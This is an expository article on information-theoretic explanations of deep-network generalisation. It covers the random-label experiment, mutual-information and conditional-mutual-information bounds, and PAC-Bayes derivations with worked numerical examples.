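# Information-theoretic explanations of generalisation in deep learning: mutual information, minimum description length and PAC-Bayes compared

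## The puzzle of generalisation and the information measures used on it

Generalisation is a model's ability to predict well on new examples from the same source as its training examples. A deep neural network is a model with many layers of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights slightly after each small batch of examples until the network's predictions match the training labels. These networks often have far more weights than training examples, enough to memorise every label, yet they usually predict new data well. Several proposed explanations are based on measures of information: how much information the weights contain about the training set, how far training moves a probability distribution over weights, how short a description the trained model has, or how much information about the input a hidden layer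 retains.

### Training error, population error and the gap

Let S be a training set of n examples, each an input X with a label Y, and let W be the network's weights. The training error is the fraction of examples in S that the network gets wrong. The population error is the expected fraction it gets wrong on new examples from the same distribution. This distribution is unknown, so practitioners estimate the population error on a test set kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the population error minus the training error. What needs explaining is a small gap together with a low training error, because a network that guesses at random also has a small gap.

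Classical learning theory analyses the whole class of functions a network could compute under some setting of its weights. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) restates the argument that if this class has limited capacity (roughly, limited flexibility in fitting arbitrary labels), then with enough data, training error is close to population error for every function in the class at once, so it does not matter which one the training algorithm picks. This gives a bound, or guaranteed upper limit, on population error. Modern networks have such large capacity that the bound is vacuous, meaning that it guarantees nothing better than random guessing.

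### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this weakness experimentally in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image classifiers once on the true labels and once on random labels, which had no relation to the images. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The CIFAR-10 networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights. The table gives the networks' accuracies without data augmentation, weight decay or dropout, the usual methods for reducing overfitting.

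| Network and dataset | True labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100.0% / 85.75% | 100.0% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100.0% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 100.0% / 52.39% | 100.0% / 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 100.0% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53% / 59.80% | 95.20% / 0.11% |

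Networks trained on random labels could only reach chance accuracy on the test set, but their training accuracy was surprisingly high, even though the team had not retuned anything. Training took only a small constant factor longer. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. When the team corrupted only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels.

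The small Inception network thus had a gap of about 14 percentage points in one run and about 90 in the other, with the same architecture, number of weights and optimiser. A quantity that takes the same value in both runs cannot explain the difference. This rules out the number of weights and the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. It also rules out Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels. The experiment comes close to measuring this directly and finds it near its maximum. Uniform stability is ruled out too. It measures how much the loss can change, in the worst case, when one training example changes, so it depends only on the algorithm and not on whether the labels are true. An explanation therefore has to depend on the data and on what the algorithm learned from them.

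One might reply that SGD can reach only a small, simple part of the class. Sterkenburg and colleagues think the experiment closes this way out too, since the same procedure did reach functions that fit random labels. Nor do the explicit devices against overfitting carry the explanation. With random cropping and weight decay the small Inception network reached 89.05% on the test images, against 85.75% without them. (There was one exception to the general picture: AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels.)

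The experiment does not contradict the classical theorems. A simple class is necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible data distribution, but a complex class may still do well on the distributions that occur in practice. Later work cast further doubt on size as the right measure. As a network grows, test error can fall, rise when the network is just large enough to fit the training set, and then fall again, a pattern known as double descent. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that a network that fits random labels also learns properties of the images, which can help or hurt when it later trains on a new task.

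### Entropy, codes and divergence

Suppose that half the images in a dataset show cats, a quarter dogs, an eighth ships and an eighth trucks. The entropy of the label is the average of log₂(1/p) over the outcomes, where p is each outcome's probability:

H(Y) = ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits.

A label with four equally common values has an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four outcomes, and a label that is always "cat" has an entropy of 0. The unit is the nat when entropy is computed with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

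Entropy can also be read as an average code length. If cat is encoded as 0, dog as 10, ship as 110 and truck as 111, the average codeword length is 1.75 bits. This is a prefix code, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can split a stream of labels without separators. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* points out that 0, 10 and 01 do not form a prefix code, because 0 is the beginning of 01.

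A prefix code with codeword lengths L₁, L₂, … exists if and only if the sum of 2^(−Lᵢ) is at most 1, a condition called Kraft's inequality. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves this by matching each codeword of length L to the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with that word, which form an interval of length 2^(−L). In a prefix code these intervals cannot overlap, so their lengths add up to at most 1. Conversely, if the codeword lengths satisfy the inequality, one can cut intervals of the right sizes from the left end of the unit interval, longest first, and read off the codewords. For the four labels, the intervals have lengths ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛ and fill the unit interval exactly.

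Those interval lengths are the probabilities. Any prefix code defines a distribution through P(x) = 2^(−L(x)), though the probabilities may sum to less than 1. Any distribution also yields a prefix code with lengths −log₂ P(x), rounded up to whole bits, so more probable outcomes get shorter codewords. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses this correspondence to treat a measure of complexity as a prior, a distribution chosen before seeing the data.

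It matters when the code is chosen, because once the data are in, anyone can design a code that sends them as the single digit 1. The tutorial shows that with a code fixed beforehand, the chance of compressing a sequence of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits is below one in a million. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a related objection to simplicity explanations. They argue that description length depends on the encoding and that no encoding is privileged, and they see little prospect of a robust theorem linking the simplicity of a single model to its generalisation. Theorems linking the two do exist for a code fixed in advance, but they leave open which code to choose, so the objection still applies to that choice.

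The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is the price of the wrong code. KL(Q||P) is the expected number of extra bits paid for using a code built for P on data that come from Q:

KL(Q||P) = Σ Q(x) log₂ [Q(x)/P(x)].

If P gives the four labels equal probability, its code uses 2 bits for each. The cat-heavy data has an entropy of 1.75 bits, so this code wastes 0.25 bits per label. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and infinite when Q can produce an outcome that has zero probability under P. Swapping Q and P generally changes the value, so the divergence is not a true distance.

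Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), measures how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Here H(X) is the entropy of X, and H(X|Y) is the average entropy that remains once Y is known. Suppose an image shows a cat, dog, ship or truck with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, which gives an entropy of 1.75 bits, and someone reveals only whether it shows a cat. If the answer is yes, which happens half the time, no uncertainty remains. If it is no, dog, ship and truck have probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. The average remaining entropy is therefore 0.75 bits, so the answer provides 1 bit of information. Mutual information is also a KL divergence, from the joint distribution of the two quantities to the distribution they would have if they were independent.

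These definitions let us quantify memorisation. A random CIFAR-10 label has an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, and 50,000 of them have about 166,000 bits. The small Inception network reproduced them all from the images, so its weights must have carried at least that much information about the training set. True labels are partly predictable from the images, so a network that finds the regularity could fit them with less information in its weights. One might therefore hope that mutual information distinguishes networks trained on true labels from those trained on random ones.

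### Why the information is often infinite

Continuous quantities pose a problem for this hope because the mutual information between them can be infinite. Let X be uniform between 0 and 1, and let T = X/2. Halving X narrows its range but loses no information. If we divide the range of T into 1,024 equal intervals, knowing which interval holds T tells us which of 1,024 intervals holds X, which is worth 10 bits. About a million intervals give 20 bits, and the intervals can always be made smaller. For continuous quantities, mutual information is the limit over ever finer divisions, so I(X;T) is infinite. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves the same for continuous functions in general, provided the output is itself a continuous random quantity.

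Hidden layers often fail this last condition, for instance when a layer has more units than the input has dimensions, but the information can still be infinite. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) proves that, for inputs with a continuous density, I(X;T) is infinite for almost every choice of weights if the units apply tanh, sigmoid or leaky-ReLU functions. A finite estimate from data therefore reflects the estimator and the dataset rather than the true value. Plain ReLU units output zero for every negative input, which can destroy information and may make I(X;T) finite.

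*How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) assumes a finite set of inputs, because computers store finitely many digits, and this makes the mutual information finite. But its value can still be uninformative. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that if X ranges over the n training inputs and no two of them produce exactly the same hidden values, I(X;T) equals log n whatever the weights are. For CIFAR-10, that is 15.6 bits both before and after training.

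The same problem arises for weights. Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023) note in *Generalization Bounds* that I(S;W) is generally infinite when the data and weights are continuous and training is a deterministic function of S, as SGD is with a fixed random seed. Storing each weight in 32 bits caps I(S;W) for the small Inception network at about 53 million bits. That is more than 300 times the number needed to memorise the random labels, so the cap cannot be used to distinguish memorising from generalising. Any usable theory has to add noise, round the values coarsely, or use a different measure.

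### Three kinds of guarantee

Theories also differ in what they guarantee. A guarantee in expectation bounds the average gap over all the training sets one might have drawn. An average gap of 5 points could mean no gap on nine training sets out of ten and a gap of 50 points on the tenth, and someone with a single training set cannot tell which case applies.

PAC-Bayes guarantees ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") hold with high probability, say 95%, over the draw of the training set. They apply to a randomised network, which draws fresh weights from a distribution Q for each prediction. Q, called the posterior, may depend on all the training data. The theory compares Q with a prior P, a distribution over weights that is chosen without the data used in the bound. Most of these bounds hold for every Q at once, so one can search for the best Q after seeing the data. The guarantee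 covers only the average over Q, so a particular setting of the weights may do worse.

A single-draw guarantee covers one network from one training run, with high probability over both the data and the randomness of training. Engineers normally deploy a single network of this kind, and Hellström and colleagues call this type of guarantee arguably the most relevant in practice. However, each guarantee applies to only one training procedure, and Q can no longer be chosen afterwards. All three types are narrower than the classical guarantee, which covers every function in the class. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) consider the classical guarantee too restrictive, because a complex class may still contain functions that generalise well.

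### The four quantities

**I(S;W)** is the mutual information between the training set and the weights. In this view, training compresses the dataset into the weights. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) describes it as a measure of how sensitive the trained model is to its data.

**KL(Q||P)** is the divergence of the posterior Q from the prior P. The quantity compressed is the change training made to a distribution over weights, measured as the extra bits needed to encode a draw from Q with a code built for P.

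**L(h)** is the number of bits needed to encode a model h under a stated code. The code compresses the trained model itself, as one would compress a file.

**I(X;T)** is the mutual information between an input X and its hidden representation T. It measures how much the network compresses each input, and the training set does not appear in the formula. If a network has memorised random CIFAR-10 labels, its last hidden layer could keep only the predicted class, which is at most 3.3 bits about each image, while its weights hold 166,000 bits about the labels.

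## Mutual information between the training data and the trained network

### Training as a noisy channel

A telephone line takes in a message and delivers a distorted copy, and information theory measures how much of the message survives. Training fits the same description. The training set S goes in and the weights W come out, with the random initialisation and the random order of the batches acting as noise. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, used this comparison to bound overfitting. If little information about S passes through to W, the average generalisation gap has to be small:

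|expected gap| ≤ √(2σ² I(S;W)/n).

The expectation is over both the draw of the training set and the randomness of training. The constant σ limits how much the loss of any fixed model varies from example to example. The loss ℓ on a random example must be σ-sub-Gaussian, meaning that ln E[e^(λ(ℓ − E[ℓ]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every real λ. Large deviations from the mean are then roughly as rare as for a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, or rarer. Any loss between 0 and 1 meets this condition with σ = ½, so for classification error the bound becomes √(I(S;W)/(2n)), with the information in nats.

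Russo and Zou (2016) had already proved a version for finite sets of models while studying the bias that arises when analysts look at the data before deciding what to report. Their version uses the mutual information between the chosen model and the training errors of all the candidates. Xu and Raginsky extended the result to infinite sets of models and replaced this quantity with I(S;W), which is never smaller but is easier to work with.

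For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the bound guarantees an expected gap of at most 5 percentage points only if the weights carry no more than 250 nats about the training set. That is about 360 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per image. The small Inception network that memorised random labels carried at least 166,000 bits (115,000 nats), so its bound is at least 1.07. A vacuous bound is appropriate here, since the network's gap was about 0.9. Unlike the VC dimension, I(S;W) depends on the data distribution as well as on the algorithm.

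Xu and Raginsky also list ways to keep the information small. If training chooses among k models, I(S;W) is at most ln k. Adding noise to the weights after training, or rounding them, can reduce it but never increase it. The Gibbs algorithm limits it by drawing the weights with probability proportional to P(w)e^(−β × training loss), where P is a distribution fixed in advance and β sets how strongly the training data influence the draw. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most β/(2n).

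### Deriving the bound

The proof rests on an inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan. For two distributions A and B and any function F whose expectations exist,

KL(A||B) ≥ E_A[F] − ln E_B[e^F].

To see why, we multiply B by e^F and normalise the result to get a new distribution. The left side minus the right side is the KL divergence of A from this new distribution, and a KL divergence is never negative. The bound follows in four steps.

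1. Let A be the joint distribution of S and W that training produces. Let B be the distribution in which S and W are independent, as if the weights came from training on some other dataset. Then KL(A||B) = I(S;W).
2. Let g(S,W) be the population loss of W minus its average loss on S, and set F = λg for some number λ. Under A, the expected value of g is the expected gap, G.
3. Under B, S is simply a test set for W, so g averages zero. Averaging over n independent examples shrinks the fluctuations by a factor of √n, and the sub-Gaussian condition gives ln E_B[e^(λg)] ≤ λ²σ²/(2n).
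4. Therefore I(S;W) ≥ λG − λ²σ²/(2n) for every λ. The choice λ = nG/σ² makes the right side largest, which gives I(S;W) ≥ nG²/(2σ²). Solving for G gives the theorem.

Xu and Raginsky apply the inequality to the training loss instead of the gap, but otherwise argue in the same way. Overfitting requires the weights to depend on the particular training set, and a small I(S;W) limits that dependence. I(S;W) is also the average KL divergence of the posterior from the best possible prior, which connects it to PAC-Bayes. However, the inequality counts every nat as if it contributed to overfitting, so the bound rises even when the weights store facts about the training set that never affect a prediction.

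An expected gap near zero could also result from large positive and negative gaps that cancel. Xu and Raginsky rule this out with a slightly looser bound, showing that the expected absolute gap is at most √(2σ²(I(S;W) + ln 2)/n).

### An example with infinite information and a small gap

Suppose the task is to estimate the mean of a Gaussian distribution from n samples, where σ² now stands for the variance of the data. The learner outputs W, the sample mean plus Gaussian noise of variance τ². The sample mean has variance σ²/n, and a Gaussian signal sent through Gaussian noise conveys half the logarithm of one plus the signal-to-noise ratio:

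I(S;W) = ½ ln(1 + σ²/(nτ²)).

With n = 100 and σ = 1, the mutual information is 0.35 nats at a noise level of τ = 0.1 and 4.6 nats at τ = 0.001. Each further tenfold cut in τ adds 2.3 nats, the information in one more decimal digit of the sample mean, so the mutual information grows without limit as τ goes to zero.

The gap does not change at all. Under squared loss, a new sample lies at an expected squared distance of σ² + σ²/n + τ² from W. For a training sample the figure is σ² − σ²/n + τ², because each training sample pulls the mean slightly towards itself. The difference is 2σ²/n, or 0.02 in this example, whatever the noise. The bound thus goes to infinity because of digits that make no practical difference to the estimate. (Squared loss also violates the sub-Gaussian condition, since its fluctuations grow without limit as W moves away from the mean.)

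Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020) point out in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* that with continuous data, revealing a single training example makes I(S;W) infinite, although revealing one example hardly counts as overfitting.

### Measuring one example at a time

Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, made the first repair considered here. They noted that the expected gap is an average of n terms, each comparing the loss on a new example with the loss on one training example Zᵢ. Applying the inequality to each term separately gives

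|expected gap| ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ √(2σ² I(W;Zᵢ)).

This bound is never looser than the original. For independent examples, the terms I(W;Zᵢ) sum to at most I(S;W), and because the square root is concave, the average of their square roots is at most the square root of their average.

The improvement is large in the Gaussian example. Even without added noise, the exact sample mean reveals little about any one sample, because the other n − 1 samples obscure it. The information is I(W;Zᵢ) = ½ ln(n/(n − 1)), about 0.005 nats for n = 100. Bu and colleagues replaced the sub-Gaussian condition with a weaker one that squared loss satisfies, and obtained a finite bound. For n = 100 and σ = 1, the bound is 0.143, about seven times the true gap of 0.02. The ratio grows with n, since the bound shrinks as 1/√n and the gap as 1/n.

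A lot of later work tries to recover the faster rate. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues relate the rate to how heavy the tails of the loss are. Their result has the slow rate when only the second moment of the loss is bounded, and approaches the fast rate as they assume bounds on more moments.

Individual-sample information is also easier to estimate, because Zᵢ stays the same size as the dataset grows. Bu and colleagues estimated it for a logistic regression with two weights, using 5,000 independent training runs, and the resulting bound fell with n much as the true gap did. A network with a million weights is still far beyond this approach. Splitting the information by example works well for bounding the expected gap, but high-probability bounds built from single examples are typically loose.

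### Adding noise at every step

Another way to keep the information finite is to train with noise. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is SGD with random Gaussian noise added to the weights at each step:

W_t = W_(t−1) − η_t × gradient + τ_t × noise,

where η_t is the step size and τ_t is the standard deviation of the noise on each weight. Suppose that no gradient is longer than L. Each step then resembles the Gaussian channel above, with the gradient as the signal, and it adds at most η_t²L²/(2τ_t²) nats about the data. By the chain rule for mutual information, the total is at most the sum over the steps, which gives

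|expected gap| ≤ √((σ²/n) Σ_t η_t²L²/τ_t²).

If n = 50,000, the loss lies between 0 and 1, and the noise on each weight is ten times the longest possible gradient step (τ = 10ηL), each step adds at most 0.005 nats. Over 10,000 steps the total is at most 50 nats, which gives a bound of 2.2 percentage points. With a tenth of the noise the bound is 22 points, and with a hundredth it is vacuous. Even the first setting is unrealistic, because independent noise on a million weights adds up to a vector about 1,000 times as long as the noise on one weight, and so about 10,000 times as long as the longest possible gradient step.

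Bu and colleagues tightened the bound by counting, for each example, only the steps that use it. With step sizes that shrink as 1/t, this improves the bound by a factor that grows like √(ln n). They also point out that the usual settings for SGLD make the noise variance proportional to 1/n. The sum then grows in proportion to n and cancels the n in the denominator, so more data no longer improves the bound.

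Another drawback of adding up the information step by step is that the total can only rise as training continues, even when the network's predictions have stopped changing.

### Recognising the training set instead of reconstructing it

I(S;W) measures how much of the training set one could reconstruct from the weights. Steinke and Zakynthinou introduced conditional mutual information (CMI), which instead measures how well someone who already has a list of candidates could pick out the training examples using the weights.

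The construction starts with a pool of 2n independent examples, arranged in n pairs. A fair coin for each pair decides which member goes into the training set. The other member is a "ghost" that the learner never sees. Write U for the list of n coin tosses. CMI is the information that the trained weights give about U when the pool is known, I(W;U | pool). For a loss between 0 and 1,

|expected gap| ≤ √(2 CMI/n).

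Once the pool is known, only one bit about each training example remains unknown. A learner that reveals k of its training examples and nothing about the rest therefore has a CMI of k bits, even if the examples are images with continuous pixel values. CMI is at most n bits, or n ln 2 nats. At this maximum the bound equals √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18, which is vacuous. The bound is below 1 only when CMI is below n/2 nats.

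When the training loss is close to zero, a linear bound is tighter. Steinke and Zakynthinou proved that the expected population loss is at most twice the expected training loss plus 3 CMI/n. For a learner with zero training loss and a CMI of 0.01 nats per example, the square-root bound limits the expected population loss to 14%, and the linear bound limits it to 3%.

CMI also unifies several older explanations of generalisation. If a learner's output depends on only k of its n training examples, which it may choose after seeing them all, its CMI is at most k ln(2n). Differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect an algorithm's output, also implies a bound on CMI.

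For ordinary network training, however, CMI is finite but too large to give a useful bound. In the Gaussian example without noise, each of the 2ⁿ ways of dividing the pool almost surely gives a different sample mean. The pool and W together therefore determine the division, so CMI equals its maximum. SGD with a fixed random seed has the same problem, because different training sets almost always lead to different weights.

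### Using predictions and losses instead of weights

Suppose a classifier takes numbers between 0 and 1 as inputs and assigns label 1 to every input above a single threshold w. A learner could choose a good threshold and then write its entire training set into w's distant decimal places. The predictions would hardly change, but the training set could be recovered from w, so every bound so far would be infinite or vacuous. Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021) used this example in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* to argue for measuring the information in a model's predictions.

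Their quantity, f-CMI, is the information about U in the predictions on all 2n examples in the pool. Because the weights determine the predictions, f-CMI cannot exceed CMI. For a class of binary classifiers with VC dimension d, they proved that f-CMI is at most d ln(2en/d) for any learning algorithm, apart from a small correction when n is close to d. Thresholds have d = 1, so with 50,000 examples the bound is 12.5 nats and the expected gap is at most about 2.2 percentage points, whatever the learner encodes in the threshold's decimal places.

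Harutyunyan and colleagues also applied the one-at-a-time idea to pairs. For each pair they measure the information between its coin toss Uᵢ and the two predictions on its members:

|expected gap| ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ E_pool[√(2 I(predictions on pair i; Uᵢ))].

In binary classification, each term involves only two predicted bits and one coin toss, and one can estimate it by training repeatedly on different random halves of a pool of examples. Using larger groups of pairs provably never tightens the bound, so the version that is easiest to compute is also the tightest in its family.

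In their main test, they trained a four-layer network with about 200,000 weights on images of the handwritten digits 4 and 9 from MNIST. They used a fixed random seed, so the bounds based on weights gave nothing useful. The new bound was non-vacuous with only 75 training examples and stayed fairly close to the measured generalisation gap. Making every layer four times wider, which increased the network to about 3 million weights, hardly changed the results. With 4,000 training examples, the larger network had a generalisation error of 1%.

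They took a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier already trained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. The f-CMI bound was consistently about three times the generalisation gap. With 20,000 training images, the gap was 5% and the bound 16%. They then trained the same network with SGLD to compare the f-CMI bound with one by Negrea and colleagues that depends on how much the gradients vary during training. After one pass through the data, the gap was about 0.02, the f-CMI bound 0.1 and the Negrea bound 0.45.

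The comparison was less one-sided for digits, where the SGLD bound was tighter for the first 12 passes through the data but later rose to very high values, while the f-CMI bound followed the generalisation gap. Early in training, f-CMI was large even though the gap was tiny. Harutyunyan and colleagues relate this to membership attacks, which try to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training set. These sometimes succeed even on models that generalise well, so a model's predictions can reveal which examples it was trained on even when it is about as accurate on new ones.

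In *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI*, Hellström and Durisi (2022) measured the information in the losses using evaluated CMI, which Steinke and Zakynthinou had introduced. With two classes, the label and a loss of 0 or 1 together determine the prediction, so evaluated CMI equals f-CMI. With ten classes, evaluated CMI can be smaller, because a loss of 1 doesn't show which wrong class the network chose.

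Their larger contribution was to derive bounds without the square root. One bound compares two coins. The first lands heads with probability equal to the training loss, and the second with probability equal to the average of the training and population losses. The KL divergence between the coins is at most the average information per pair. Another bound applies only when the training loss is zero, and limits the population loss to at most the average information per pair divided by ln 2.

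Suppose that a network fits its training set perfectly and misclassifies each new image with probability p. If it classifies both images in a pair correctly, the losses give no information about the coin toss, but if it misclassifies one, that image must be the ghost. The information per pair is therefore p ln 2 nats, which gives the following bounds.

| True population error | Information per pair (nats) | Square-root bound | Two-coin KL bound | Zero-training-loss bound |
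|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0069 | 11.8% | 1.4% | 1% |
| 5% | 0.0347 | 26.3% | 6.8% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.0693 | 37.2% | 13.4% | 10% |

(The square-root bound does better than this when the mistakes fall on a few hard images, because it takes the root separately for each pool before averaging.)

Hellström and Durisi repeated the digit experiment with 75, 250, 1,000 and 4,000 training examples. The KL bound was much tighter than the square-root bound, and it was also tighter on CIFAR-10. At the three smaller sizes every network reached zero training error, and the zero-training-loss bound was the tightest. At 4,000 examples some networks made training errors, so this bound no longer applied. Their bounds stayed numerically accurate when they randomised labels or varied the width, depth and learning rate, so evaluated CMI does reflect the difference between true and random labels, which the capacity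 measures failed to capture.

### Exactly tight bounds and other refinements

Since 2024, researchers have extended these bounds to other losses and measures of information, and have removed the remaining slack. *Generalization Bounds via Conditional f-Information* (Wang and Mao, 2024) replaces the KL divergence in CMI with a broader family of divergences and covers both bounded and unbounded losses.

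Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Exactly Tight Information-theoretic Generalization Bounds via Binary Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, reached exact equality for any bounded loss. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two distributions with their average. For two coins with biases a and b it equals

JS(a,b) = h((a + b)/2) − ½h(a) − ½h(b),

where h is the entropy of a single biased coin. *Heterogeneity Matters even More in Distributed Learning* (2025) uses twice this quantity, and its bounds also improve on CMI-type bounds in some cases.

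For classification error, the equality has a simple derivation. Suppose we pick one member of a pair at random and record whether the network trained on it and whether the network gets it wrong. The chance of a mistake is the training error if it was a training example and the population error if it was a ghost. The mutual information between the two yes-or-no answers is, by definition, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the training error and the population error. We can therefore calculate the population error exactly from this information and the training error. If the training error is 0 and the information is 0.00698 nats, the population error is 2%. Dong and colleagues extend the result to other bounded losses by first converting them into binary variables. They also improve the weight-based bounds by conditioning on one member of each pair instead of both, and overcome limitations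 of earlier bounds on some convex optimisation problems.

Lu, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors*, place many of these results in one framework. They draw the n training examples from a pool of n + m and vary m. With m = 1, one example is left out, and CMI measures the information the weights contain about which one. As m goes to infinity, the framework connects CMI to the original I(S;W) bounds. Leaving one out takes far less computation, since for n = 75 there are 76 possible training sets, against about 4 × 10²² possible outcomes of 75 coin tosses, but the bound is looser. If the missing example can be identified from the weights, as it usually could be when training is deterministic, the bound is about 1.5 for n = 75, which is vacuous.

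The framework of Lu and colleagues also yields new bounds that are tighter than the earlier ones in the cases they examined. They rank the output-based measures from loosest to tightest: predictions, losses, the difference between the two losses in a pair, and losses converted to binary variables, for which the bound is exact.

All of these bounds concern the average gap. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) bounds the probability of a large gap in one training run. It reduces S and W to a yes-or-no event, "the gap exceeds η", and uses the fact that discarding detail cannot increase a divergence. If S and W were independent, the probability of this event would be at most 2e^(−nη²/(2σ²)). For n = 50,000, a loss between 0 and 1 and a gap of 5 points, this limit is 2e^(−250). With I(S;W) = 10 nats,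 the probability in actual training can rise to about 4%, although the expected gap is at most 1 point. The method matches the best earlier inequality for the KL divergence and gives tighter ones for several other divergences, including Jensen-Shannon.

### Does evaluated CMI merely restate the test error?

Evaluated CMI includes the losses on the ghost half of the pool. Computing it this way therefore requires n labelled examples that the network never trained on, and one could instead count the network's mistakes on them. With 4,000 such examples, a standard inequality puts the population error within about 2 percentage points of the test error with 95% confidence, after a single training run. The information-theoretic bound requires many training runs and applies only to their average. The objection is stronger for the exactly tight bounds, because they convert the training and population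 errors into an information measure and then back again.

One reply is that evaluated CMI does not measure test error. A network that is equally bad on both halves of the pool can have a high test error and an evaluated CMI of zero. Predictions on unseen examples alone are also not enough to detect the generalisation gap. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe a learner that memorises its training set and gives the same answer for every other input. Its predictions on the ghosts contain no information about U, yet it has a gap. Evaluated CMI does track the gap, but one can also find the gap by subtracting the training error from the test error.

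A better reply is that the ghost examples are a device for proofs, and one can bound the information without collecting them. The VC result above does this for binary classifiers, and Hellström and Durisi prove a similar result for more than two classes. Harutyunyan and colleagues also derive a bound from stability, meaning how much the prediction on a training example changes, on average, when another example replaces it in the training set. These proofs bound the information using a property of the learner, so the guarantee doesn't require a test set.

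This supports using CMI to prove theorems, but the measurements on networks still do not explain generalisation. The figures for the digits and CIFAR-10 come from observed predictions and losses, not from the VC or stability results. They show that the networks behaved similarly on training images and unseen images, but not why SGD produced such networks. The VC bounds do not explain this either, because they are vacuous for networks that can fit random labels. An explanation would need an upper bound on evaluated CMI that follows from the training procedure and the data distribution and is small for true labels.

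## PAC-Bayes bounds for randomised networks

Unlike the mutual information estimates above, a PAC-Bayes bound can be computed from a single training set, without unseen examples. It grows with the divergence of a randomised network's posterior Q from its prior P. Let L̂(Q) and L(Q) be the training error and population error, each averaged over draws from Q.

### Two forms of the bound

David McAllester proved the classic bound in 1999. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, use a sharpened version. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every posterior Q satisfies

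L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √[(KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)].

Langford and Seeger (2001) found a tighter form, which compares the two error rates as if they were the biases of two coins:

kl(L̂(Q)||L(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n,

where kl(q||p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]. To use it, one computes the right side and finds the largest population error that satisfies the inequality. McAllester's form follows from Pinsker's inequality, kl(q||p) ≥ 2(p − q)².

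The two forms differ most when the training error is small. Suppose n = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and the training error is zero. With a KL of 5,000 nats, McAllester's form limits the population error to 22.4% and the kl form limits it to 9.5%. With 500 nats, the limits are 7.1% and 1.0%.

### Deriving the kl form

For a network with fixed weights w, let F(w) = n kl(L̂(w)||L(w)), which is large when the training error L̂(w) is far from the population error L(w).

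1. *Moment bound.* If we fix w before seeing the data, the number of training errors k follows a binomial distribution. In the expectation of e^F the unknown L(w) cancels, which leaves the sum over k of C(n,k)(k/n)^k(1 − k/n)^(n−k). This is at most 2√n. Since P does not depend on the data, the same limit holds when we average over weights drawn from P.
2. *Markov's inequality.* A non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the training set therefore satisfies E_P[e^F] ≤ 2√n/δ.
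3. *Change of measure.* The Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which also gave the mutual-information bound, yields E_Q[F] ≤ KL(Q||P) + ln E_P[e^F]. The right side is at most KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ).
4. *Averaging.* Because kl is convex, n kl(L̂(Q)||L(Q)) is at most E_Q[F]. Dividing by n gives the theorem.

Only step 2 is probabilistic, and it does not involve Q. If the training set satisfies the condition in that step, the remaining steps hold for every Q, including one that an optimiser found using the same data. The prior P, however, cannot depend on the training set, because step 1 would fail if it did.

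### Gaussian posteriors and flat minima

Most experiments use Gaussian distributions, for which the KL divergence has a simple formula. If a single weight has prior mean μ₀ and standard deviation s₀, and posterior mean μ and standard deviation s, then

KL = ½[ln(s₀²/s²) + (μ − μ₀)²/s₀² + s²/s₀² − 1].

When the weights are independent, the total divergence is the sum of the divergences for each weight. Suppose the prior for one weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and training moves the mean to 0.1. If the posterior keeps the standard deviation at 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 nats. Narrowing the standard deviation to 0.01 raises the divergence to 2.3 nats, and narrowing it to 0.001 raises the divergence to 4.6 nats.

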